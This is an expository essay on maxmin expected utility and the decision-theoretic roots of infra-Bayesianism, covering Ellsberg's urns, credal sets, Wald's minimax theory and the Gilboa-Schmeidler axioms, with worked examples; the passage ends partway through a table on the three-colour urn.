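# Maxmin expected utility, robust control and the origins of infra-Bayesianism in decision theory

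## What is ambiguity, and what does infra-Bayesianism do with it?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, decision and learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2020 as a series of online posts. While a Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be, an infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of distributions, and it ranks its options by their worst expected result over that set. Statisticians, economists, control engineers and operations researchers had worked with sets of probabilities and worst-case choice for decades before that, often under other names, but few published sources compare their mathematics with Kosoy and Appel's. They all address the problem of how to choose when the evidence does not determine a probability.

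### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with *states*, *acts* and a *utility function*. The states are the ways things might be, exactly one of which is true. The acts are the agent's options. The utility function gives a number r(a, b) for how good act a is in state b. If the agent also has a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each state, it can calculate each act's *expected utility* by multiplying the act's utility in each state by that state's probability and adding the results. The Bayesian rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

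The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if they had a prior and maximised expected utility with it. On this view, an observer can infer a person's prior from their choices, even about one-off events, so the probabilities need not come from dice or statistics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect *risky* if its outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, and *ambiguous* if they are unknown or only partly known. Infra-Bayesian writers usually call ambiguity *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. The label is a little unfair to Knight. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) points out that he was asking whether objective probabilities exist, and that he thought people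 without them would form an estimate and act on it anyway. The paper credits John Maynard Keynes with the first formal account, also in 1921, of beliefs that numerical probabilities cannot represent.

### Ellsberg's two urns

We can use two urns to test whether ambiguity affects choice. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but the agent does not know how many of each. Someone draws one ball at random from each urn. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used this set-up (with the urn numbers reversed) to argue that many reasonable people do not choose as Savage's axioms require and do not wish to.

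*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis (2024), works through the example with four bets. Bet A pays $100 if the ball from urn I is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D pay the same for red and black from urn II. Subjects usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they value C and D less than A and B.

No prior produces that pattern. Let q be the agent's probability that the ball from urn II is red, and let utility be linear in money. Bet C has an expected payoff of 100q, so it is worth 100q to the agent, and bet D is worth 100(1 − q). These values add up to 100 whatever q is, and so do the values of A and B, whatever probability the agent has for urn I. If C and D were each worth less than either of A and B, they would add up to less than A and B do, which contradicts the equal totals. This holds even if the agent thinks one colour is more likely.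 An agent who suspects that urn II is mostly black can value bet C less, but must then value bet D more by the same amount.

Ordinary risk aversion does not explain these preferences either. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximiser with any increasing utility for money ranks them only by the probability of winning. To prefer A to C and B to D, the agent would have to think both red and black less likely from urn II than from urn I. Ranking the bets by their worst *outcome* also fails to explain the preferences, because the worst outcome is always $0 and all four bets would tie.

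The behavioural evidence is good but not overwhelming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the analogous preferences in Ellsberg's one-urn problem as a robust feature of many subjects' responses, but also cites experiments from 2012 and 2016 in which they were rarer than people generally suppose. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein: outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet often knows something you don't, and a subject who carries that suspicion over to the urns can make Ellsberg's choices while using ordinary probabilities. Ellsberg cared less about how many people made these choices than about whether they made them deliberately. When he presented the urn problem to Savage, Savage violated his own axioms and stood by his choices.

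### Credal sets and lower expectations

Suppose the agent declines to name one probability of red for urn II and says only that it lies somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Its belief is then a set of distributions. A *credal set* is a nonempty set κ of probability distributions that is closed (it contains the limits of its own sequences) and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to Isaac Levi and the general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. The *lower expectation* of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over the set:

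$$\underline{E}_\kappa[f] = \min_{\nu \in \kappa} E_\nu[f]$$

The decision rule is to choose the act whose lower expectation of utility is highest. Economists call this *maxmin expected utility* and have derived it from axioms on preferences.

For urn II, the lowest permitted probability of red is 0.4, so bet C is worth 40. The lowest permitted probability of black is also 0.4 (1 − 0.6), so bet D is worth 40 too. One distribution is enough for urn I, and it gives red and black a probability of 0.5 each.

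| Bet | Pays $100 if | Value with a prior of ½ for both urns | Value with the credal set [0.4, 0.6] for urn II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the ball from urn I is red | 50 | 50 |
| B | the ball from urn I is black | 50 | 50 |
| C | the ball from urn II is red | 50 | 40 |
| D | the ball from urn II is black | 50 | 40 |

No prior could give this pattern, which also keeps the symmetry between the colours. The figure of 40 depends on the width of the interval, though. Kosoy writes the interval as ½ − t to ½ + t, which makes each bet on urn II worth 100(½ − t), and nothing about the urn fixes t at 0.1. An agent who took "unknown" literally would use the whole range from 0 to 1 and pay nothing for either bet.

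The lower expectation of two bets held together can exceed the sum of their separate lower expectations. Bets C and D together pay exactly $100 whichever ball comes out, so the pair is worth 100. Each bet alone is worth only 40, because the worst distribution for C has few red balls and the worst for D has few black ones. An agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between C and D wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever the proportion q of red balls. If the agent takes the worst case over the whole gamble, coin included, the coin toss has a lower expectation of 50, against 40 for either bet chosen outright. A Bayesian never gains by randomising in this way. Ellsberg noticed this, and stresses in a footnote that his subjects never get to choose both the colour and the urn.

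The set of distributions an agent has in mind need not be convex. Urn II holds a whole number of red balls, so an agent who is sure that the number is from 40 to 60 has only 21 distributions in mind. We can still require sets to be closed and convex because, as Kosoy remarks, replacing any set with its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set that contains it) does not change the worst case. She omits the proof, but it is short. Let m be the greatest lower bound of the expected value of f over the original set.

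- A weighted average of distributions has an expected value equal to the same weighted average of their expected values. Each of these is at least m, so the average is at least m.
- If a sequence of distributions converges, the expected values of f converge too (f being continuous, where there are infinitely many states). A limit of numbers that are at least m is at least m.
- The enlarged set still contains all the original distributions, so its lower bound cannot be above m.

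So the bound is exactly m before and after. The 21 distributions, the two extreme ones alone, and the full interval from 0.4 to 0.6 all give the same value for every bet on the draw. Two different closed convex sets, however, always give different values for some bet. If one set contains a distribution that the other lacks, then by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a bet whose expected value is strictly lower under that distribution than under any distribution in the other set. Each complete pattern of lower expectations therefore corresponds to exactly one closed convex set.

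It matters whether the distributions are over single draws or whole sequences of draws. Suppose someone draws from urn II twice, putting the first ball back, and a new bet pays $100 if the colours match. The chance of a match is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 with 40 or 60 red balls, and 0.50 with 50. An agent who thinks the urn holds either 40 or 60 red balls should therefore value the bet at $52, while an agent who allows everything from 40 to 60 should value it at $50. For a single draw, the two beliefs have the same convex hull, so an agent who expects to see more than one draw has to form the hull from distributions over whole sequences.

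### True hypotheses that leave something out

Ellsberg's subjects gave economists a reason to take sets of probabilities seriously. Kosoy and Appel's reason came from learning theory, and it would hold even if every experimental subject satisfied Savage's axioms.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, begins by distinguishing realizable from non-realizable settings. In a *realizable* setting, one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, and a Bayesian learner's predictions converge on what really happens. In a *non-realizable* setting, no hypothesis is exactly right, and this convergence is no longer guaranteed. Kosoy and Appel argue that any agent that is part of the world is in a non-realizable setting, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other, more complex agents, while the agent's hypotheses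 must be simple enough for it to compute. Brittany Gelb's more recent introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, motivates the theory in the same way, with an agent that does not or cannot consider the true environment possible when it starts to learn.

The damage can be permanent. For any program that assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence, there is a world that runs the same program and then outputs whichever bit the program rated less likely. In that world, the program never gives the bit that occurs a probability above ½, however much data it sees, even though the sequence is deterministic. The program fails because the world does more computation than the program does.

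Such an agent may still have a hypothesis that correctly describes part of its environment. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0". As a credal set, this contains all distributions over infinite bit sequences in which the even-numbered bits, say, are 0 with certainty. The set is closed, and it is convex because averaging two such distributions gives another. A bet that pays 1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 1. For an odd-numbered bit, a bet on 0 and a bet on 1 both have a lower expectation of 0. The agent will therefore pay almost 1 for a bet that an even-numbered bit is 0, but nothing for a bet on an odd-numbered bit. These lower bounds on its expected payoff hold no matter what produces the odd-numbered bits.

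In a March 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy whether a Bayesian could put a prior over all the distributions in the set and average them. She answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that the agent knows nothing about. For instance, if the average treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin flips, the agent will pay 49 cents for a one-dollar bet on any of them, and a world that can compute the agent's bets can make it lose every time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) similarly describes ambiguity that "should not be averaged away".

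The theory still uses probability. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes an agent with an ordinary prior over hypotheses, each of which is a convex set. If the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent is supposed to learn this and exploit it. This claim is stronger than the urns can support, and it requires conditions on which collections of sets an agent can learn. An agent whose only hypothesis concerns the even-numbered bits will ignore an easy pattern in the odd-numbered ones. To use that pattern, it also needs more precise hypotheses.

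### What Kosoy and Appel claimed as new

The simplest beliefs in infra-Bayesianism are credal sets, known as *crisp* beliefs. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers only these for most of its length, then turns to more general objects. The crisp part of the theory combines Levi's and Walley's representation of belief with the worst-case rule, which raises the question of how original it is. Kosoy and Appel raised this question themselves in August 2020, in the technical post that followed their introduction. They wrote that others had already studied sets of distributions under the name of imprecise probability, and that the mathematician Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations (rules for valuing quantities under which, as with the lower expectation, the value of a sum need not equal the sum of the values). They said they had found this work only after reaching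 the ideas on their own. They also expected that their first three theorems were already somewhere in the literature on convex analysis.

Seven months later, on AXRP, Kosoy gave a slightly different account. She said that infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, but that she had read little about it and had probably heard of it only vaguely when the idea came to her. The two accounts are compatible if "independently" means without having studied the literature. Neither shows how much of the mathematics is new.

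The 2020 post names two innovations that its authors had not found elsewhere. One is to attach extra data to the distributions in the set, including a number for what the agent would have gained had it observed something else, so that a plan that looked best in advance still looks best after each observation. The other is the treatment of environments that respond to the agent's actions, which links the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Kosoy said on AXRP that "our main novelty is creating this connection" to reinforcement learning.

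Both claims are that a search found no earlier work, and the two people making them had come to the older literature late, so the claims need checking against it. The claim about updating would be false if an earlier rule for sets of probabilities already carried equivalent data. The claim about reinforcement learning covers two problems that need to be checked separately. Operations researchers had worked on planning against a *given* set of possible environments long before 2020. The harder problem is learning from experience which set is right, with a bound on how much reward the agent forgoes while it learns.

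## Why treat nature as an opponent?

Abraham Wald, who built a general theory of decisions between 1939 and 1950, introduced worst-case choice to statistics. According to the University of St Andrews biography *Abraham Wald*, he pointed out in a 1939 paper that the two main problems of statistics at the time, estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis, are special cases of a single decision problem.

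### Wald's decision problem

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) starts with a random process whose distribution F is unknown to the statistician, except that it belongs to a given class Ω. The statistician makes some observations and then takes a decision d. A *loss function* W(F, d) gives the loss from taking decision d when F is the true distribution. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector who doesn't know what proportion of a batch of goods is defective examines a sample, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. The loss from accepting is zero if that proportion is below a tolerable level, and grows as the proportion rises above it. The loss from rejecting grows as the proportion falls further below that level.

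A *decision rule* δ is a plan, fixed in advance, for which observations to make, when to stop, and what to decide after each possible result. It may randomize at any step. Its *risk* r(F, δ) is the expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations if F is true. Its *risk function* gives this risk for each F in Ω.

Sometimes one rule is at least as good as another for every F and better for some. In Wald's example, a statistician sees nine draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must decide whether its mean is negative. Deciding by the sign of the sample average never has a higher risk than deciding by the sign of the median, and it has a lower risk unless the true mean is so close to zero that neither decision counts as wrong. Wald calls a rule *admissible* if no other rule beats it in this way.

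Most pairs of rules do not compare so neatly, because each does better for some values of F. If the statistician has a prior over Ω, they can average each rule's risk with it and take the rule with the lowest average, which Wald calls a *Bayes solution*. Without a prior, they can use the *minimax rule*, which has the lowest maximum risk:

$$\sup_{F \in \Omega} r(F, \delta_0) \le \sup_{F \in \Omega} r(F, \delta) \quad \text{for every } \delta$$

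Wald thought it generally reasonable to minimise the highest risk when no prior exists or the statistician does not know it. If we count loss as negative utility, this is the same as maximising the lowest expected utility over Ω.

### The minimax theorem

Wald showed that his decision problem has the form of a *zero-sum game*, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The statistician chooses δ, and an opponent called nature chooses F. This let him draw on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann had proved in 1928. Suppose the agent and its opponent each have finitely many options, and let P be the table of the agent's payoffs. Each player may randomise, the agent with probabilities x and the opponent with probabilities y. Then, as Kosoy states the theorem,

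$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{\mathsf T} P y = \min_y \max_x \, x^{\mathsf T} P y$$

On the left side of the equation, the opponent knows x when it chooses y, while on the right the agent knows y when it chooses x. Since the two sides are equal, neither player gains by learning the other's probabilities in advance.

The minimax theorem can fail if the agent can't randomise. With the two bets on the unknown urn, an agent that must pick one colour can guarantee an expected payoff of only 40. If nature had to choose the probability of red first, the agent could bet on the likelier colour and expect at least 50. An agent that chooses its bet by tossing a fair coin can also guarantee 50 when it moves first.

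The theorem can also fail with infinitely many options. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost certainly, so whoever moves second has the advantage. A common set of conditions that excludes such cases is that each side chooses from a compact convex set and the payoff is continuous and linear in each choice separately. Roughly, a compact set has no sequences that grow without bound or converge to a point outside the set. A credal set over finitely many states is compact and convex, and so is the set of the agent's randomised choices among finitely many acts.

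Compactness is a restrictive requirement in statistics. Even the class of all normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because the mean can be arbitrarily large. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, a paper with the same title as the later book, Wald (1949) dropped the requirement when the data are discrete and replaced it with a weaker one when they are continuous. This let him show that minimax rules exist for most statistical problems in the literature of the time.

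### Estimating the bias of a coin

A prior is *least favourable* if the lowest average risk the statistician can achieve under it is as high as possible. Such a prior is nature's best strategy in the game. Wald gives a test for finding one. If a rule δ is the Bayes solution for some prior ξ, and its highest risk equals its average risk under ξ, then δ is minimax and ξ is least favourable. δ is minimax because any other rule has an average risk under ξ at least as high as δ's, and a rule's highest risk cannot be below its average risk.

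We can apply the test to a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The statistician tosses it 100 times, sees X heads, and estimates p. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. The obvious estimate is X/100. Its risk is its variance, p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 1/400 when the coin is fair.

Consider (X + 5)/110 instead. Its variance is 100p(1 − p)/110². On average it misses p by (5 − 10p)/110, and the square of this is (25 − 100p(1 − p))/110². When we add the two, the terms in p cancel:

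$$r(p) = \frac{25}{110^2} = \frac{1}{484} \quad \text{for every } p$$

This estimator is also a Bayes solution. Under squared error the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, which is (X + 5)/110 for the prior Beta(5, 5), a bell-shaped distribution centred on ½. The estimator's risk is the same for every p, so its highest risk equals its average risk. The estimator is therefore minimax, and Beta(5, 5) is least favourable.

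Minimax lowers the worst risk from 1/400 to 1/484, or by about 17%. But the obvious estimate has the lower risk whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71, and for a coin with p = 0.05 the minimax risk is more than four times as high. For n tosses the minimax estimator is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its advantage shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 tosses it improves on the obvious estimate only if p lies between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at p = ½ it lowers the risk by only 2%.

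The least favourable prior changes as well, from Beta(5, 5) for 100 tosses to Beta(50, 50) for 10,000. Nobody's opinion of a coin should depend on how often they plan to toss it, so this prior cannot be a belief about the coin. The prior also depends on the loss. If we divide the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors about very biased coins count for more, the least favourable prior is uniform. The Bayes solution for that prior is X/n, which has constant risk 1/n, so it is minimax by Wald's test.

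### Why Wald needed priors

Wald wrote that in many problems the statistician cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist it is usually unknown. He discussed Bayes solutions mainly because they appear in his *complete class theorem*. A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is at least as good for every F and better for at least one. Wald proved that under very general conditions the Bayes solutions form a complete class, if we include rules that are Bayes only in the limit of a sequence of priors. Under further restrictions, the ordinary Bayes solutions suffice. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald 1947) contains an earlier, related result, in which the rule inside the class need only be at least as good for every F.

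With finitely many distributions F₁, …, Fₖ, a geometric argument explains why priors appear:

1. Represent each rule by the list of its k risks, which is a point in k-dimensional space.
2. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex.
3. If a rule is admissible, no achievable point is at least as low in every coordinate and lower in one.
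4. A hyperplane therefore separates the achievable set from the region below the rule's point. Its coefficients cannot be negative, because that region extends downwards without limit in every coordinate.
5. Divide the coefficients by their sum. They are now a prior, and the rule has the lowest average risk under it.

So a statistician who rejects priors but avoids inadmissible rules still chooses a rule that is optimal under some prior. The converse does not quite hold, since a rule can be optimal under a prior that gives some distribution zero weight, yet do needlessly badly under that distribution. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers which rules remain, with finitely many distributions and decisions, once inadmissible ones are excluded.

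Wald's example has two candidate distributions and a fixed number of observations. The Bayes solutions accept the second distribution if the data are more than c times as probable under it as under the first, and the prior affects only c. A statistician with no prior can therefore ignore every other kind of rule and choose c by another criterion, such as the rule's worst-case risk. *Complete Class*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, goes further and uses theorems of this kind as a foundation for consequentialism.

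### From an unknown parameter to a set of priors

A statistician often knows something about p without knowing enough to choose a single prior. In the early 1950s, Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed a rule for this case that statisticians now call *Gamma-minimax*. The statistician specifies a set Γ of priors and picks the decision rule whose highest average risk across the priors in Γ is lowest. If Γ contains one prior, this is the Bayes rule. If Γ contains every prior, it is Wald's minimax rule, because some priors put all their weight on a single F, and no average can exceed the maximum. If we again count loss as negative utility, Gamma-minimax is maxmin expected utility with Γ (or its closed convex hull) as the credal set and whole decision rules as the acts. It is therefore the infra-Bayesian rule for crisp beliefs, applied before any data arrive.

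Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann made a related proposal in 1952. They suggested that the statistician use a best-guess prior π, but accept only rules whose worst risk stays below a chosen limit. We can turn this into a set of priors. Let Γ contain every mixture (1 − ε)π + εq, where q may be any prior at all. The highest average risk of a rule over Γ is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,(\text{average risk under } \pi) + \varepsilon\,(\text{worst risk})$$

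Changing ε trades the two quantities against each other, just as moving the limit does.

For the 100 tosses, let π be uniform and consider only estimators of the form (X + a)/(100 + 2a). Minimising the expression above gives a = 1 + 1.5ε/(1 − ε) for ε up to 8/11, and a = 5 for larger ε. The table gives risks in units of 1/10,000.

| Estimator | Best in this family for | Average risk under the uniform prior | Worst risk |
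|---|---|---|---|
| X/100 | no ε | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| (X + 1)/102 | ε = 0 | 16.3 | 24.0 |
| (X + 1.375)/102.75 | ε = 0.2 | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| (X + 5)/110 | ε ≥ 8/11 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Within this family, full minimax is the right choice only for someone who gives their best guess less than about 27% of the weight.

Peter Huber applied the same kind of mixture to the data in 1964. In his *contamination model*, a fraction 1 − ε of the measurements follow a normal distribution and the rest follow an unknown one. The sample average's worst-case variance is infinite in this model, because the unknown distribution can be arbitrarily wide. Assuming symmetric errors, Huber found the estimator with the lowest worst-case variance for large samples. It treats measurements near the centre as the average does and limits the influence of distant ones. The credal set for the unknown urn has this form too. If the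 draw is fair with probability 0.8 and arbitrary with probability 0.2, the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The lower expectation of a bet on red is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40.

### Who sees the coin land?

The minimax theorem lets nature know the agent's probabilities, but not how the agent's coin falls. The difference is worth 10 in the urn problem. Suppose the agent bets on red after heads and on black after tails. It is sure of 50 only if nature fixes q before the toss. If nature sees the coin first, it can choose q = 0.4 after heads and q = 0.6 after tails, which leaves the agent with

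$$\tfrac12 \min_q 100q + \tfrac12 \min_q 100(1-q) = 40$$

An average of minimums never exceeds the minimum of the average, so a nature that sees the coin is at least as dangerous as one that doesn't. When nature sees the coin, randomising gains the agent nothing.

Wald allowed randomised rules throughout. Kosoy remarks that these become ordinary choices if the agent's options are probability distributions over acts. This gives the 50, since nature then responds to the distribution as a whole. But in their 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic policies, for two reasons. First, to represent environments that predict the agent, they use the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever departs from the prediction. This does not work with randomised policies. Second, a randomised policy presupposes random bits that the rest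 of the world can neither observe nor influence, except through the agent's action, and an agent that is part of the world may have no such bits.

A deterministic agent can still act randomly if the source of randomness is in the environment. The agent decides to consult a random number generator, then acts on what it reads. The generator may be biased, insecure or missing. For example, a chip might output too many zeros in a strong magnetic field.

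In the urn problem, the credal set then encodes the order of moves. A state consists of a coin result and a ball colour. Suppose that in every permitted distribution the coin is fair and independent of the ball, and the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. The lower expectation of betting by the coin is then 50. Without independence, if the probability of red need only lie in that range after heads and after tails, the lower expectation falls to 40. So an agent with a deterministic policy can still benefit from a coin, but only if the coin is fair and independent of the ball under the agent's hypothesis.

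Statisticians have had their own reasons to avoid randomisation. In *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (1951), Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz studied when a deterministic rule can match a randomised one. It can if there are finitely many distributions and decisions and the data are continuous, because the fine detail of the measurements can then supply the randomness. They also gave counterexamples with infinitely many distributions.

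### An opponent that may not exist

When the adversary is real, who moves first is a matter of fact. If the urn's owner watches the coin and then adjusts the balls, the toss is worth 40. If the owner filled the urn last week and cannot influence the coin, the toss is worth 50 in advance, but once the coin has landed, the agent holds a bet on one colour and values it at 40. The urn's history cannot settle whether the agent should judge the plan before or after the toss, because that is a question about the agent.

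Kosoy writes that choice with credal sets has the same structure as a zero-sum game. The opponent in a game is an actual agent or algorithm, but with credal sets it is "just a mathematical representation" of aversion to uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify. Diffractor and Kosoy, who call the opponent Murphy, use the worst case to guarantee a lower bound on the agent's performance, and an agent that faces no adversary will do better than this bound.

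If treating nature as an opponent is only a way of writing down aversion to ambiguity, nobody has to believe that coins come from a malicious mint that draws their biases from Beta(5, 5). But this reading also removes one justification for minimax. An agent whose opponent gains from its losses has reason to expect something like the worst case. Without such an opponent, the case for minimax has to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's preferences or the value of a guarantee.

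### A complete class theorem without randomisation

Kosoy and Appel proved a complete class theorem of their own in 2020. They assume finitely many states, observations and actions, known probabilities of each observation in each state, and a known payoff for each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each observation, so it has an expected payoff in each state. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other deterministic policy does at least as well in every state and better in one, which is Wald's admissibility within a smaller set of rules. The theorem says that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some infradistribution over the states. (An infradistribution is the general infra-Bayesian belief, which can attach constants to distributions as well as collecting them in a set.)

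The proof builds the infradistribution from the chosen policy. With normalisation included, it gives each state a bonus equal to that policy's best payoff in any state minus its payoff in that one. It then values every policy at its lowest sum of payoff and bonus in any state. The chosen policy has the same sum in every state. Any policy with different payoffs must do worse than the chosen one in some state, so it gets a lower value.

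A small example shows how far this goes beyond Wald. Suppose there are two states, no observations, and three policies. The bonuses that make policy P optimal are 0 in state 1 and 50 in state 2.

| Policy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Lowest payoff plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Q | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 100 | 50 |

P is Pareto-optimal, but no prior or credal set makes it optimal. Let m be the lowest probability of state 1 that a credal set permits. The lower expectation of P is 10 + 50m and that of Q is 100m, so P can match Q only if m is at most 0.2. The lower expectation of P is then at most 20, whereas that of R is always at least 50. Making P optimal therefore requires the bonuses. Wald would discard P, because a fair coin toss between Q and R has expected payoffs of 75 and 50, which beat P in both states.

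Wald's theorem includes randomised rules among the alternatives, and ordinary priors are then enough. Kosoy and Appel exclude randomised rules, so more policies are undominated, and a wider class of beliefs is needed to justify them. They also conjectured, but had not proved, the stronger result that an infradistribution can reproduce a whole ranking of policies if the ranking meets a convexity condition. The theorem they did prove is weak support for the idea that a rational agent must hold an infradistribution, because it provides a belief for every policy that no other deterministic policy dominates, including P. The bonuses in that belief are also calculated from the payoffs of the policy they are meant to justify.

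## Which preferences does maxmin expected utility represent?

When an agent has no real opponent, one way to justify the worst-case rule is to derive it from the agent's preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms that an agent satisfies exactly when it ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Their 1989 journal article has the same axioms and theorem.

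### Acts that pay in lotteries

Savage's acts give a definite outcome in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act gives a *lottery*, a gamble with known probabilities, in each state. For example, a horse race could decide the state, and a roulette wheel could then decide the outcome. A *constant act* gives the same lottery whichever horse wins.

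The lotteries make it possible to mix acts. If f and g are acts and α is between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives, in each state s, the lottery f(s) with probability α and g(s) with probability 1 − α. The wheel spins after the race, and nature has no influence over it. Nature therefore cannot see the coin land before choosing the state, so an even mixture of the red and black bets on the unknown urn is worth 50. Later authors derived the same rule for Savage's acts, without lotteries.

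### The six axioms

f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means that it strictly prefers f to g, and f ~ g means that it is indifferent between them.

1. **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
2. **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts with the same constant act does not change their order. For every constant h and every α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
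3. **Continuity.** No act is infinitely better or worse than another. If f ≻ g ≻ h, then some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 give αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h.
4. **Monotonicity.** If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** Mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off. If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The agent strictly prefers some act to another.

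Expected utility requires a stronger second axiom, in which h can be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. For the unknown urn, let f be the bet on red and let g and h both be the bet on black. The agent is indifferent between f and g, so full independence would make it indifferent between the even mixture of f and h, worth 50, and the bet on black, worth 40. A constant h cannot hedge, so certainty independence allows the agent to value the mixture at 50. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preferences.

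The fifth axiom makes the rule pessimistic. If the agent were always indifferent between the mixture and f, the first four axioms would reduce to expected utility with a single prior. If the agent always weakly preferred f to the mixture, it would rank acts by their *highest* expected utility over a set.

### What the theorem makes unique

The theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a nonempty closed convex set C of priors such that

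$$f \succeq g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)]$$

The function u values each lottery at its expected utility and is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. C is unique if and only if the sixth axiom holds, since any set of priors represents the preferences of an agent that is indifferent between all acts. When there are infinitely many states, the priors in C need only be finitely additive, whereas most probability theory requires countable additivity.

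However, the uniqueness of C depends on the decision rule. Suppose an agent considers every proportion of red balls in the unknown urn possible, from 0 to 1, and values a bet at 0.6 times its lowest expected utility plus 0.4 times its highest. A bet on either colour is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. This agent ranks every bet on the draw exactly as a maxmin agent with the interval [0.4, 0.6] does, because both value a bet with utility x on red and y on black at (x + y)/2 − 0.1|x − y|. An observer who sees only these choices can therefore infer the interval [0.4, 0.6] only by assuming that the agent uses the maxmin rule.

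### From the axioms to a set of priors

It is easy to check that the maxmin rule satisfies the axioms. The proof in the other direction builds C from the preferences.

For constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem supplies u. By continuity and monotonicity, every act f is as good as some lottery, and we can use the utility of that lottery as the value of f. Monotonicity also implies that this value depends only on the list a of utilities that f gives in the various states. Call it I(a). The axioms give I four properties:

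- I(a) ≥ I(b) if a is at least b in every state, by monotonicity.
- I(λa) = λI(a) for λ ≥ 0. This comes from mixing with a lottery of utility zero.
- I(a + c) = I(a) + c for any constant c, which follows from mixing with other constant acts.
- I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). When I(a) = I(b), this is uncertainty aversion, since the even mixture of a and b is worth at least I(a). When I(a) is larger, add the difference to b as a constant, use the equal case, and subtract the constant again.

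Now let b be a list with I(b) > 0. The lists a with I(a) > 1 form a convex set. A second convex set contains the lists that lie below the constant 1 or below b/I(b), together with their mixtures, and I is at most 1 on this set. The two sets don't overlap, so a hyperplane separates them. As in Wald's complete class theorem, the hyperplane's coefficients form a prior, P_b. Under P_b, the expected value of any list a is at least I(a), and the expected value of b is exactly I(b).

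C is the closed convex hull of all these priors. The expected value of a is at least I(a) under every prior in C and exactly I(a) under P_a, so I(a) is the minimum. (If I(a) is zero or negative, we first add a constant to a.) With the unknown urn, the bet on red yields the prior with 40% red balls, the bet on black yields the prior with 60% red balls, and their hull is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

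### The urn with three colours

Ellsberg's second urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability λ of drawing a black ball can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of drawing a yellow one is 2/3 − λ.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest probability of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 33⅓ |
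| B | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RY | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 | 33⅓ |
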